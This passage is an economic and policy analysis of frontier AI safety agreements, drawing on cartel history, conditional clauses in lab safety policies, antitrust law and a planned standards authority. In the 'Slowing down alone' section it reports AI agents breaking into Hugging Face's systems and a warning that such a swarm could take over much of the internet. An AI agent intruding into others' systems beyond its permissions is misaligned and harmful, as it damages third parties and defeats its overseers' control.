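Much of the difference depends on what counts as cheating. The older samples combine secret cheating with open quarrels over how to divide shares. Levenstein and Suslow separated the two in their case studies and found that bargaining problems ended about a quarter of the episodes. They included cases where members invited a newcomer to join and then couldn't agree on its share, so entry probably played a part in more than a third of the breakdowns.

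The last row comes from *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010), which covers 81 cartels convicted in the United States or the European Union. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average. Investigations, or members who confessed in return for leniency, ended 66 of them. Growing competition from outsiders ended seven, and cheating ended six.

The figure of seven is probably too low as well. The cartel for methionine, an additive in animal feed, officially ended because of an antitrust case, but an outsider had already made it hardly worth keeping. Monsanto had entered with a new liquid version, refused to take part, and grown until the cartel had little effect on the price. One member, Rhône-Poulenc, was already in trouble over vitamins, and it gave the authorities evidence about methionine but kept quiet about another cartel that was still profitable.

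None of these samples is random. Prosecutors picked some of the cartels, and historians picked others because they left good records or had eventful histories. Many came to light only because they were failing, since a member that expects little more profit has less to lose by confessing. The samples may also miss cartels that collapsed within months, before anyone noticed them, and cartels that kept newcomers out for decades and are still secret. So the true share of agreements that entry destroys could be higher or lower than any figure in the table.

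### American railroads in the 1880s

The Joint Executive Committee, founded in 1879, was a cartel of railroads that carried grain and other freight from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. American law did not yet forbid such agreements. The committee gave each railroad a share of the traffic and published weekly figures, so members could see whether the others were taking more than their share.

Two more railroads entered while the committee was operating, the Grand Trunk in 1880 and the Chicago and Atlantic in 1883. The members accepted both and renegotiated the shares to include them, as Robert Porter describes in *A Study of Cartel Stability* (1983).

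That kept the committee going, but price wars broke out in 1881 and 1884, each the year after a newcomer arrived. The timing suggests that an extra member made the agreement harder to keep, although two cases are weak evidence and another price war broke out in 1885 without a new arrival. Historians also disagree about how well the committee worked. Paul MacAvoy argued that the railroad cartels failed because nobody could stop members from cheating, but later writers have disputed this.

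Whether the agreement survived entry depends partly on whether one counts it as a single cartel with interruptions or as a series of short ones. In their survey, Levenstein and Suslow count three separate agreements among Midwestern railroads, which lasted an average of 1.7 years.

Congress created a federal regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, in 1887. The survey notes that scholars often attribute this to the railroads' repeated failure to make their own agreements last. A regulator backed by the state could enforce terms that the railroads had failed to maintain voluntarily.

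### British shipping lines, 1879 to 1929

British shipping companies ran their cartels openly and called them conferences. Each conference covered a route, set the freight rates and divided up the sailings. It also paid customers a rebate, typically 10%, if they used only its ships for six months and then kept doing so for another six to nine. A merchant who tried a newcomer's ships could lose a tenth of a year's freight bill.

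Scott Morton (1996), in *Entry and Predation*, studied 47 attempts to enter the shipping routes from Britain to South Africa, India and the Far East, which were run by cartels called conferences. The conferences started a price war in 14 cases. In the rest, they let the newcomer in or came to some other arrangement with it. A typical war lasted three months and halved the rates to the ports that the newcomer served. When Austrian Lloyd began sailing to Bombay in 1881, the rate fell from 20 rupees to 5. The line stayed on the route, and the rate returned to 20 rupees.

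Six of the 14 wars drove the newcomer out, and in the other eight the conference eventually admitted the line it had fought. Including those eight, the conferences accepted 36 of the 47 entrants.

The conferences were much more likely to fight young newcomers than older ones. They fought eight of about 14 lines that were less than five years old, but only six of the 33 older lines. They eventually accepted 32 of the older lines and four of the young ones. Controlling for size and trade conditions, Scott Morton estimated that being young raised the chance of a price war by about 36 percentage points. Companies with large fleets were less likely to face one.

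Scott Morton's explanation is that young lines had less money. An established company had built up cash reserves and could survive months of losses, but a new one had usually spent its money on ships. Fighting a rich newcomer was expensive and likely to fail, so the conferences mostly didn't try. They fought when they thought the newcomer might run out of money first, and found out by fighting whether they were right.

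Inexperience is a less likely explanation, because a typical founder had spent ten years managing someone else's shipping company before borrowing money from relatives to start his own. But Scott Morton couldn't observe the companies' wealth directly, so she used age and fleet size as proxies, and she had only 47 cases. A government subsidy made no clear difference to whether incumbents fought a line, though it may have helped in particular cases. Japan's NYK line, for example, had its government's support and pushed its way into the Far Eastern conference in stages between 1893 and 1901.

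Podolny and Scott Morton (1999) found in *Social Status, Entry and Predation* that the conferences were 40% less likely to fight entrants whose owners had high social status. The members may have trusted these owners to keep an agreement, or status may simply have been another sign of wealth.

Members didn't always agree on how to respond, because a rate war or a new member cost some of them more than others. In 1903, the Bombay conference cut its rates to the Persian Gulf to punish a newcomer, the Strick Line. Within weeks, some members were discussing whether to offer Strick a monthly sailing to Bombay if it left the Gulf. The head of the Clan Line objected that there was no room for Strick and wanted to keep fighting.

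### Vitamins in the 1990s

In 1991, Roche of Switzerland, BASF and Merck of Germany, and Takeda of Japan began fixing the price of vitamin C. The Chinese producers, who had a cheap fermentation process, did not join, and the higher price helped them sell more. By 1995 the four companies had lost so many sales that they stopped fixing the price.

In vitamin B6, where a related cartel operated, the Chinese share of the world market rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, according to Levenstein and Suslow. Roche later told the European Commission that by the first half of 1994 the members had recognised that their agreement could no longer work. Chinese exports were also the main reason the cartels in vitamins B1 and B2 ended, although members of the B2 cartel had been cheating as well.

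Roche and BASF also fixed the prices of vitamins A and E, which are harder to make and where Chinese producers were not yet a serious threat. Those cartels lasted until the authorities broke them up in 1999. Since much the same companies ran them in much the same way, the entry of new firms probably explains much of the difference in outcome.

The Chinese producers did not oppose price fixing in principle. American buyers later sued them for running their own vitamin C cartel from 2001.

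### Admit, buy, fight or let the agreement lapse

Members that face a newcomer have four options, and past cartels have tried all of them.

Shipping conferences most often responded to a new firm by admitting it, and the railroads did the same. Admission takes some business from existing members, so it is easier in a growing market. When trade was growing, a conference could give a newcomer six sailings a year without cutting its members' sailings. Scott Morton found fewer price wars on routes where trade was growing quickly.

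Members can also buy the newcomer. The makers of organic peroxides, chemicals used in plastics, agreed that Akzo would buy two of their smaller competitors and Laporte a third. Their cartel began in 1971 and was the oldest in Levenstein and Suslow's sample of 81. Buying works only if the newcomer's owners want to sell, and it may encourage others to start companies in the hope of being bought.

Fighting a new firm is riskier for a cartel because the firm can complain to regulators. A cartel of European makers of insulated heating pipes tried to drive out Powerpipe, a Swedish competitor, partly by luring away its key managers. Powerpipe complained to the European Commission, which investigated and fined the cartel.

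Of the 81 cartels, 36% acted against outsiders, for example by refusing to license technology or starting targeted price wars. In most versions of the analysis, these cartels were about twice as likely as others to collapse in a given year for reasons other than an outside investigation. The estimate is uncertain, and fighting outsiders may not have caused the collapses, since a cartel under threat has more reason to fight.

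The evidence on discipline among members is a little clearer. Cartels that had agreed in advance how to compensate one another when sales missed their targets were over 80% less likely to collapse in this way, while those that retaliated against cheats were roughly three times as likely to do so. Again, the retaliation may have been a result of the cartel's problems rather than a cause.

Finally, members can let the agreement lapse, as the vitamin producers did. This tends to happen when the outsider is too strong to drive out and has no reason to join. A low-cost Chinese vitamin maker could gain more by taking customers from the cartel than by accepting a quota inside it.

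Whether members fight a newcomer therefore depends most on its funding, while its costs and room to grow matter more to whether it accepts an invitation to join. Shipping lines that joined a conference got high rates and a guaranteed number of sailings, which was usually better than competing for every cargo.

### How much of this applies to AI?

Like the founders of the young shipping lines, many founders of new AI companies spent years at an established company before starting their own. But they have far more money, as Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion shows. Youth was a good sign that a shipping line would soon run out of cash, but it isn't for an AI company. Incumbents that tried to exhaust a well-funded lab would therefore be starting the kind of fight that the shipping conferences mostly avoided.

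The incumbents don't seem to be trying to keep newcomers out. Alphabet invested in Discovery Loop, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents computing power to Reflection. Labs do hire one another's leaders, as Meta did with Safe Superintelligence's chief executive. Hiring a newcomer's leader can weaken it, as Powerpipe's rivals intended, but there is no sign that Meta did it to defend a safety agreement.

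The AI industry has used two of the other options, admission and, in effect, acquisition. xAI joined the Seoul commitments and later the Accord. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, which had much the same effect as buying a competitor.

xAI matched the incumbents within two years, and that speed is a reason for concern. Even in the samples with shorter-lived cartels, the cartels lasted nearly four years on average, and Levenstein and Suslow note that entry becomes more likely as outsiders have more time to respond. The first White House commitments are only a little over three years old, so their survival so far doesn't show that they can withstand entry.

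But safety agreements don't attract new firms the way cartels do. A cartel raises prices, which attracts the firms that later destroy it. A safety agreement doesn't make its members richer, so it gives nobody a new reason to start a lab. It may help existing newcomers by delaying a model that customers are waiting for, but people would be founding AI companies with or without an agreement.

Safety agreements are also public and have a lawful aim, so members can openly invite a newcomer, publish its promises and hire auditors without fearing that the records will be used to convict them. In Levenstein and Suslow's sample, cartels that worked through a trade association were much less likely to collapse on their own but more likely to end through an investigation. A safety agreement can use an industry body with much less risk of ending that way.

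AI companies also give up less than cartel members did when they admit a newcomer. The railroads had to give up traffic to the Grand Trunk, whereas Anthropic and Google lose nothing obvious if Reflection signs the Accord, and their own restraint puts them at slightly less of a disadvantage. They also have no quotas to renegotiate, and quotas were one of the main things cartels fought over.

Safety agreements have much less to offer a newcomer than shipping conferences did. A conference could promise a new shipping line a share of its extra profits, but joining a safety agreement mostly means more work and perhaps some slower releases. A well-funded lab could easily decide, as the Chinese vitamin makers did, that it does better outside the agreement.

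Even then, unlike the members of the vitamin B6 cartel, the labs inside the agreement would still gain something from their own restraint.

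## Can one newcomer release incumbents from their own promises?

Under the companies' written policies, one careless newcomer with a strong enough model could release Anthropic from its strictest promises and let OpenAI loosen some of its safeguards. Google DeepMind has kept similar flexibility. But none of the three seems to have publicly used such a clause because of a newcomer, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed parts of their work without waiting for anyone else.

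### What the three companies wrote

As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained its promise not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate protections, whatever its rivals did. The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy if other developers made no similar commitments, but until it did so, the default was to stop.

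Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that default. Version 3.4 (2026), dated 8 July, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic will keep or improve its current protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. It hopes to follow its recommendations for the industry too, but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

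Its promises to delay a model depend on its rivals. They cover only "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that come with a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration in progress. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
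- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if one competitor is close behind and can't show that its model is safe, so a single newcomer could release Anthropic from both. A secretive newcomer might do this without building anything, because neither promise takes effect unless Anthropic has good evidence about its competitors. Safe Superintelligence, for example, shows outsiders almost nothing, which could leave Anthropic unable to rule out that it has a rival model.

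OpenAI added its own clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. But in August it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the clause may change.

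Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that some precautions do society little good unless all relevant developers take them. Whether the company follows its own protocols may therefore depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It revised the framework in September 2025 and seems to have kept this passage.

| Company | What a rival can do to loosen the promise | What the company must still do |
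|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Build, or be about to build, a highly capable model without a strong argument that it is safe | Keep its current protections against weapons misuse; publish regular risk reports |
| OpenAI | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Keep stronger safeguards than that rival; announce the change |
| Google DeepMind | Fail to adopt similar protocols | The passage sets no minimum |

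A newcomer that never releases its model can't trigger OpenAI's clause, but it can affect Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's clause is the most loosely worded, since a rival could arguably trigger it just by having no safety framework.

### How one release spreads

Suppose four labs each have a new model that could help hackers, and each needs three months to finish its safeguards. Each has promised to wait unless a comparable rival releases first. Their models score 100, 95, 90 and 85 on a test of capability, and each lab considers a rival comparable if the rival's model scores no more than five points below its own. A newcomer that has made no promises has a model that scores 86 and releases it immediately.

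| Step | Who goes ahead | Score | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Newcomer | 86 | It made no promise |
| 2 | Lab C and Lab D | 90 and 85 | The newcomer is comparable to both |
| 3 | Lab B | 95 | Lab C is comparable |
| 4 | Lab A | 100 | Lab B is comparable |

Lab A would never have treated the newcomer as a rival, because the newcomer was 14 points behind. Lab A launches its model anyway, because each lab in between has freed the next one up from its promise. A newcomer scoring only 80 would have had the same effect by freeing Lab D first. No lab has broken its promise, but all five models are now on the market without finished safeguards.

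Small changes to the example stop the chain. If "comparable" means within four points, the newcomer still releases Labs C and D, but Lab B is five points ahead of Lab C and keeps waiting, so Lab A does too. If Lab B's promise were unconditional, Lab A would also keep waiting, but Lab B would lose customers to the three labs below it.

Slow confirmation also helps. If each lab takes a month to confirm that a comparable rival has gone ahead, Labs C and D are released from their promises after one month, Lab B after two, and Lab A after three, by which time Lab A has finished its safeguards.

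OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival would weaken the chain but not stop it. Suppose full safeguards count as 80 points and the newcomer's as 20, and each lab cuts its own to ten points above those of the rival that released it from its promise. Labs C and D would drop to 30, Lab B to 40 and Lab A to 50. All four labs would have weaker safeguards, but Lab A, which has the strongest model, would keep the most protection.

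A newcomer may also never get close enough to the leaders to release them from their promises, because newcomers rely partly on what they learn from the leaders. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, partly because the Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If that is right, a lab that holds back its best model also makes it harder for a newcomer to catch up. Holding back a model does less to slow a newcomer like xAI, which could afford to do its own research on a large scale.

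### The case for depending on rivals

Anthropic defends its new policy by arguing that stopping alone could make the world less safe. It says that if a careful developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reports.

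The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to look too hard for danger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that declaring a model dangerous could trigger very costly precautions or even a pause, so the company had an incentive to find that its models fell short of the threshold. Without an automatic pause, Anthropic can admit more freely that a model is risky.

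The main argument is stronger for some kinds of risk than for others. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one model with weak safeguards, so four labs achieve little by holding back once a fifth has released an equally capable model. Holding back does more to reduce the risk of loss of control, at least if each lab that goes ahead adds to the total risk.

Anthropic's policy keeps its protections against weapons misuse regardless of what rivals do, even though one careless rival can undo most of the benefit. Its promises to delay highly capable models depend on rivals' behavior, although those models carry much of the risk of losing control of AI. The burden on the company probably explains this difference better than the risk does. The protections already exist, whereas a delay could last for months and lose the company its lead.

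### The case against

Under these clauses, the least careful firm can set the standard for everyone. Anthropic worries that a careless developer would set the pace if others stopped, but in the example the newcomer also determines how much safety work the other four finish. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, was among the critics of OpenAI's clause when it appeared.

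Each company also decides for itself whether its condition has been met. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve each risk report. If the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from rivals' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report, and the company must explain how its models and precautions compare with its competitors'. These checks are useful, but everyone who makes the decision has a role at Anthropic.

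OpenAI would have to announce any adjustment, so outsiders could see that it had used its clause, but they would find it hard to judge how much it had loosened its safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, criticizes the framework for saying so little about how much assurance safeguards must provide, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment".

A promise that depends on every rival cooperating may never take effect. In June 2026, Anthropic pledged to slow down only if all its rivals did. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the software blog Tech Trenches, described this as a pledge "that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The objection gets stronger as new labs arrive, since any one of them can refuse to slow down.

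### Has a newcomer released anyone?

No company seems to have publicly invoked one of these clauses. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced an adjustment, and Anthropic's July 2026 policy still said that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The nearest case came in February, when Anthropic rewrote its policy and gave up its unilateral promise because of what rivals might do. It cited AI developers in general, and its closest rivals at the time were other incumbents.

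Existing competitors may also be enough to keep Anthropic's promises from applying. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One promise to delay requires clear evidence that no competitor will "soon" match Anthropic, which will be hard to find in such a close race. The other requires strong evidence about the safety of every competitor with a highly capable model. If OpenAI or Google can't provide that evidence, the promise doesn't apply, whether or not a newcomer can.

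This could matter soon because Anthropic has warned investors that it may be close to meeting its own definition of dramatically faster progress. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The policy's test differs slightly because it covers AI capabilities as a whole and uses progress made without much help from AI as the baseline.

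### Slowing down alone

OpenAI slowed down first. Altman said the company paused its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It acted because of its own accident and didn't make the pause conditional on what other labs did.

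In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that all frontier companies should slow down. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. But he wrote that an extra year or two of safety research on current models could now greatly reduce the risk. He also worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet.

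He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

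Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI said it would do the same. The second step needs other companies, and Musk's response showed that their cooperation might be hard to get. He endorsed Amodei's call but said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

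Outside evaluators could make it easier to trust promises that depend on what rivals do. METR now has access to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle tell each whether the other was still holding back, without passing on technical secrets. It couldn't report on a newcomer that refused it access. METR's access may also be narrower than Amodei proposed. Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that labs have stopped short of full employee-like access to protect their intellectual property.

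By the end of November, Anthropic had gone further on its own. It had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. According to Lawfare, a company that pauses alone avoids most antitrust trouble because it has made no agreement with a competitor.

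Anthropic's wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. That roughly indicates how much restraint he thinks is practical for one company, although he calls Anthropic's rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait.

Tech Trenches doubts that the training delay means much, since outsiders never saw the original date and only Anthropic decides when it has done enough. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. The blog also reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. If so, Anthropic has accepted a substantial competitive loss without a promise from any rival.

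In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. But he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He did not make this conditional on what rivals do, which is hard to reconcile with the argument in Anthropic's policy that stopping unilaterally could make things worse.

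Competition from newcomers is a weak reason to skip pauses this short. If a newcomer is six months behind and both companies otherwise move at the same speed, a six-week pause leaves the incumbent four and a half months ahead. Four such pauses would use up nearly all of the lead. Other incumbents are the more immediate problem, since a rival six weeks behind can catch up during the first pause.

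## Do incumbents' agreements shut newcomers out?

No safety agreement so far seems to have kept a newcomer out of frontier AI. A lab that has signed nothing can still hire researchers, rent chips and sell its models. This could change if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set up the standards authority they are planning and customers or governments require its approval.

### The charge against incumbents

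Critics say that the fixed costs of a safety rule burden small companies more and that the companies writing a rule can choose one that suits them.

When Amodei published his November proposals for Congress, David Sacks called them "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry uses regulation for its own benefit, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, wrote that big labs could absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

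Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, cares more about who writes the rules. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, but said nobody disputed the need for guardrails.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson objects to companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts collusion between rivals. In September, he said they want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes a shorter version: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging."

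The two requests fit together in the way Ferguson fears. If incumbents agreed to slow down, newcomers could take their customers, as the Chinese vitamin makers took the cartel's. Regulation that kept newcomers out would remove this threat. But a sincere safety agreement would also need protection from careless newcomers, so we can't tell from the requests alone whether the motive is safety or profit.

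Ferguson's comments in August also suggest that barriers to entry are currently low. He called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

### What compliance costs

The argument about fixed costs is plausible but untested, because no frontier developer seems to have published what it spends on complying with safety agreements, and the critics haven't offered measurements either.

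If audits, tests and the staff to manage them cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, and about four days of Reflection's computing bill from SpaceX. A start-up that can't afford $20 million probably can't afford to train a frontier model.

The charge is much stronger if the rules also apply to models that aren't at the frontier. A company that adapts an open model for hospitals might spend $50,000 on training and couldn't pay for a $500,000 audit. Sacks's custom models are in this position. Safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and modify, so there will be some pressure to extend the rules to them.

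Magic, Cohere and Reflection all wrote safety frameworks, though they have far less money than Google. Meta could easily have afforded to follow the EU code but refused to sign it. These cases are weak evidence that the costs are bearable, because a start-up that gave up on frontier AI after seeing the likely costs wouldn't appear in these records.

Delays may cost more than audits. An incumbent can cover a 90-day delay with sales of its existing models, whereas a newcomer may have nothing to sell. But if the delay applies only to the most capable models, it slows the leaders and gives newcomers time to catch up.

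### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release. It would be patterned on the private body that oversees American brokerage firms. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported nine days later that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, it would:

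- support outside organisations that test models before release
- set guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- define how labs should carry out their existing voluntary commitments
- set qualifications for independent auditors

The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members thought the center lacked the resources.

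李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that SAFA would write the standards and benchmarks that determine which models it evaluates. The planners didn't expect Meta or many developers of open models to be in the first round, though SAFA's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. The membership rules were still undecided.

If Meta were outside at first, it would face fewer tests but have no say in standards that may later apply to it. For example, a rule that developers must be able to switch off their models would suit companies that run their best models on their own servers, but Reflection couldn't comply with it. 李 reports that some people in the industry already worry that SAFA will make it hard for open developers to help set standards.

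The choice of benchmark also affects which companies SAFA would evaluate. If it used a test of hacking ability with a low threshold, it could end up evaluating a young lab that makes a single cyber-defence tool. With a high threshold, it might evaluate only its founders until a newcomer had nearly caught up with them.

Very little about SAFA seems to have been settled by December 2026. None of the three companies appears to have announced its launch, so any claim that it already exists needs confirmation from one of them. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. The Accord's signatories are due to choose their external auditors by the end of the month, probably before SAFA can say who is qualified.

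### Who can join the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum has clearer rules than SAFA, and they favour large companies. In *Membership*, the Forum asks for a commitment to safety and to the joint work, and for evidence that a firm has "the expertise and resources to develop or deploy at scale frontier AI models". Elsewhere on the page, the Forum says "develop and deploy", so it is unclear whether a lab that releases nothing could qualify.

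These criteria make sense for a technical group, since a company that has never trained a large model has little to teach the others about training one. But under them a newcomer can join only after it has reached the frontier, or at least raised the money to do so. By mid-2025 xAI had matched the incumbents, but it wasn't among the Forum's six members. The membership list doesn't show whether xAI applied.

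A company that fails to get into the Forum can still sell its products, but it doesn't receive the members' warnings. A company with a small safety team probably needs those warnings more than Google does.

### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and plain limits on output, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

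Under antitrust law, an agreement to slow down AI could count as a limit on output, and a concern for safety may not justify it. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society said that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court wouldn't accept the argument that competition itself was the problem.

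Companies are usually allowed to agree on technical standards, but they can abuse the process. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against approving plastic pipe, which the steel makers said was a fire hazard. Many local governments followed the association's code, so losing the vote cost the plastic makers sales. The Supreme Court ruled against the largest steel producer in 1988. SAFA could raise the same problem if governments or big customers adopted its standards and its founders controlled the votes.

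A single company is generally free to refuse to deal with a rival. When a group refuses together, whether that is legal depends largely on what the group controls. In a 1985 case about a buying cooperative that had expelled a shop, the Supreme Court said such an expulsion wasn't automatically illegal unless the group had market power or controlled something firms needed to compete. AI companies probably don't need the Forum's warnings to compete, but they might need approval from a SAFA-qualified auditor if hospitals and banks wouldn't buy a model without it.

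Federal law partly protects joint research ventures and standards bodies that notify the government. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses rather than triple that amount. For standards bodies, the protection doesn't extend to the companies taking part, and a body qualifies only if its procedures are open and balanced and include a way to appeal. SAFA would therefore have a legal as well as a political reason to let newcomers in.

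### The waiver the labs asked for

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). By October the request had apparently grown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

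Amodei and Altman may both be right, because different kinds of cooperation carry different risks. The table is based mainly on analyses by Mondaq and Holland & Knight, with a last column added to show the likely effect on newcomers.

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk without a waiver | Likely effect on newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing vulnerabilities, attacks and incident reports | Low, if companies leave out prices, costs and business plans | Hurts those who don't get the information |
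| Joint testing and safety research | Low, if each company sets its own timetable | Helps if members publish their methods |
| One company slowing down alone | Very low, because there is no agreement | Helps them catch up |
| Common safety standards | Depends on the content and on who can take part | Can exclude them |
| Agreed limits on training, capabilities or release dates | High | Helps those outside the agreement, unless regulation also binds them |

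The firmest support for the low-risk cases is a 2014 cybersecurity statement by the Justice Department and the FTC, which said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has cited the statement and offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who held the job under Biden, also thinks that genuine safety work needs no exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller agrees that companies have more room than the debate suggests.

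Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted clearer guidance. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The department and the FTC are updating their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026).

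Guidance wouldn't stop private lawsuits. On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous. They may struggle to prove that a few approving posts amounted to an agreement. Still, a cautious company lawyer could see the case as a reason to keep competitors out of discussions. It would be unfortunate if that also discouraged companies from sharing warnings.

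### Making an agreement open to newcomers

Incumbents can answer much of the charge that their agreements shut newcomers out by admitting any developer that accepts the duties, giving smaller developers votes on the standards, and publishing the tests and pass marks well in advance. If all the test questions were public, however, a lab could train its model on them. An authority could instead publish the method, some sample questions and the pass mark, and keep the other questions secret.

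Scaling fees to size would address the simplest complaint. Suppose SAFA costs $100 million a year and has five members, four that each spend $10 billion a year and a newcomer that spends $500 million. Equal fees of $20 million would take 0.2% of each large member's spending and 4% of the newcomer's. Fees proportional to spending would be about $1.2 million for the newcomer and $24.7 million for each of the others, or roughly 0.25% of spending for everyone. The large members might then expect more votes, which would bring back the problem Gomez complained about.

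Some safety costs shouldn't be lower for smaller companies. If a lab with 50 employees has a model as capable as a large company's, its test of whether the model can help someone make biological weapons has to be just as thorough. A shared fund could pay for the test, so that a small lab doesn't have to choose between skipping it and leaving the market.

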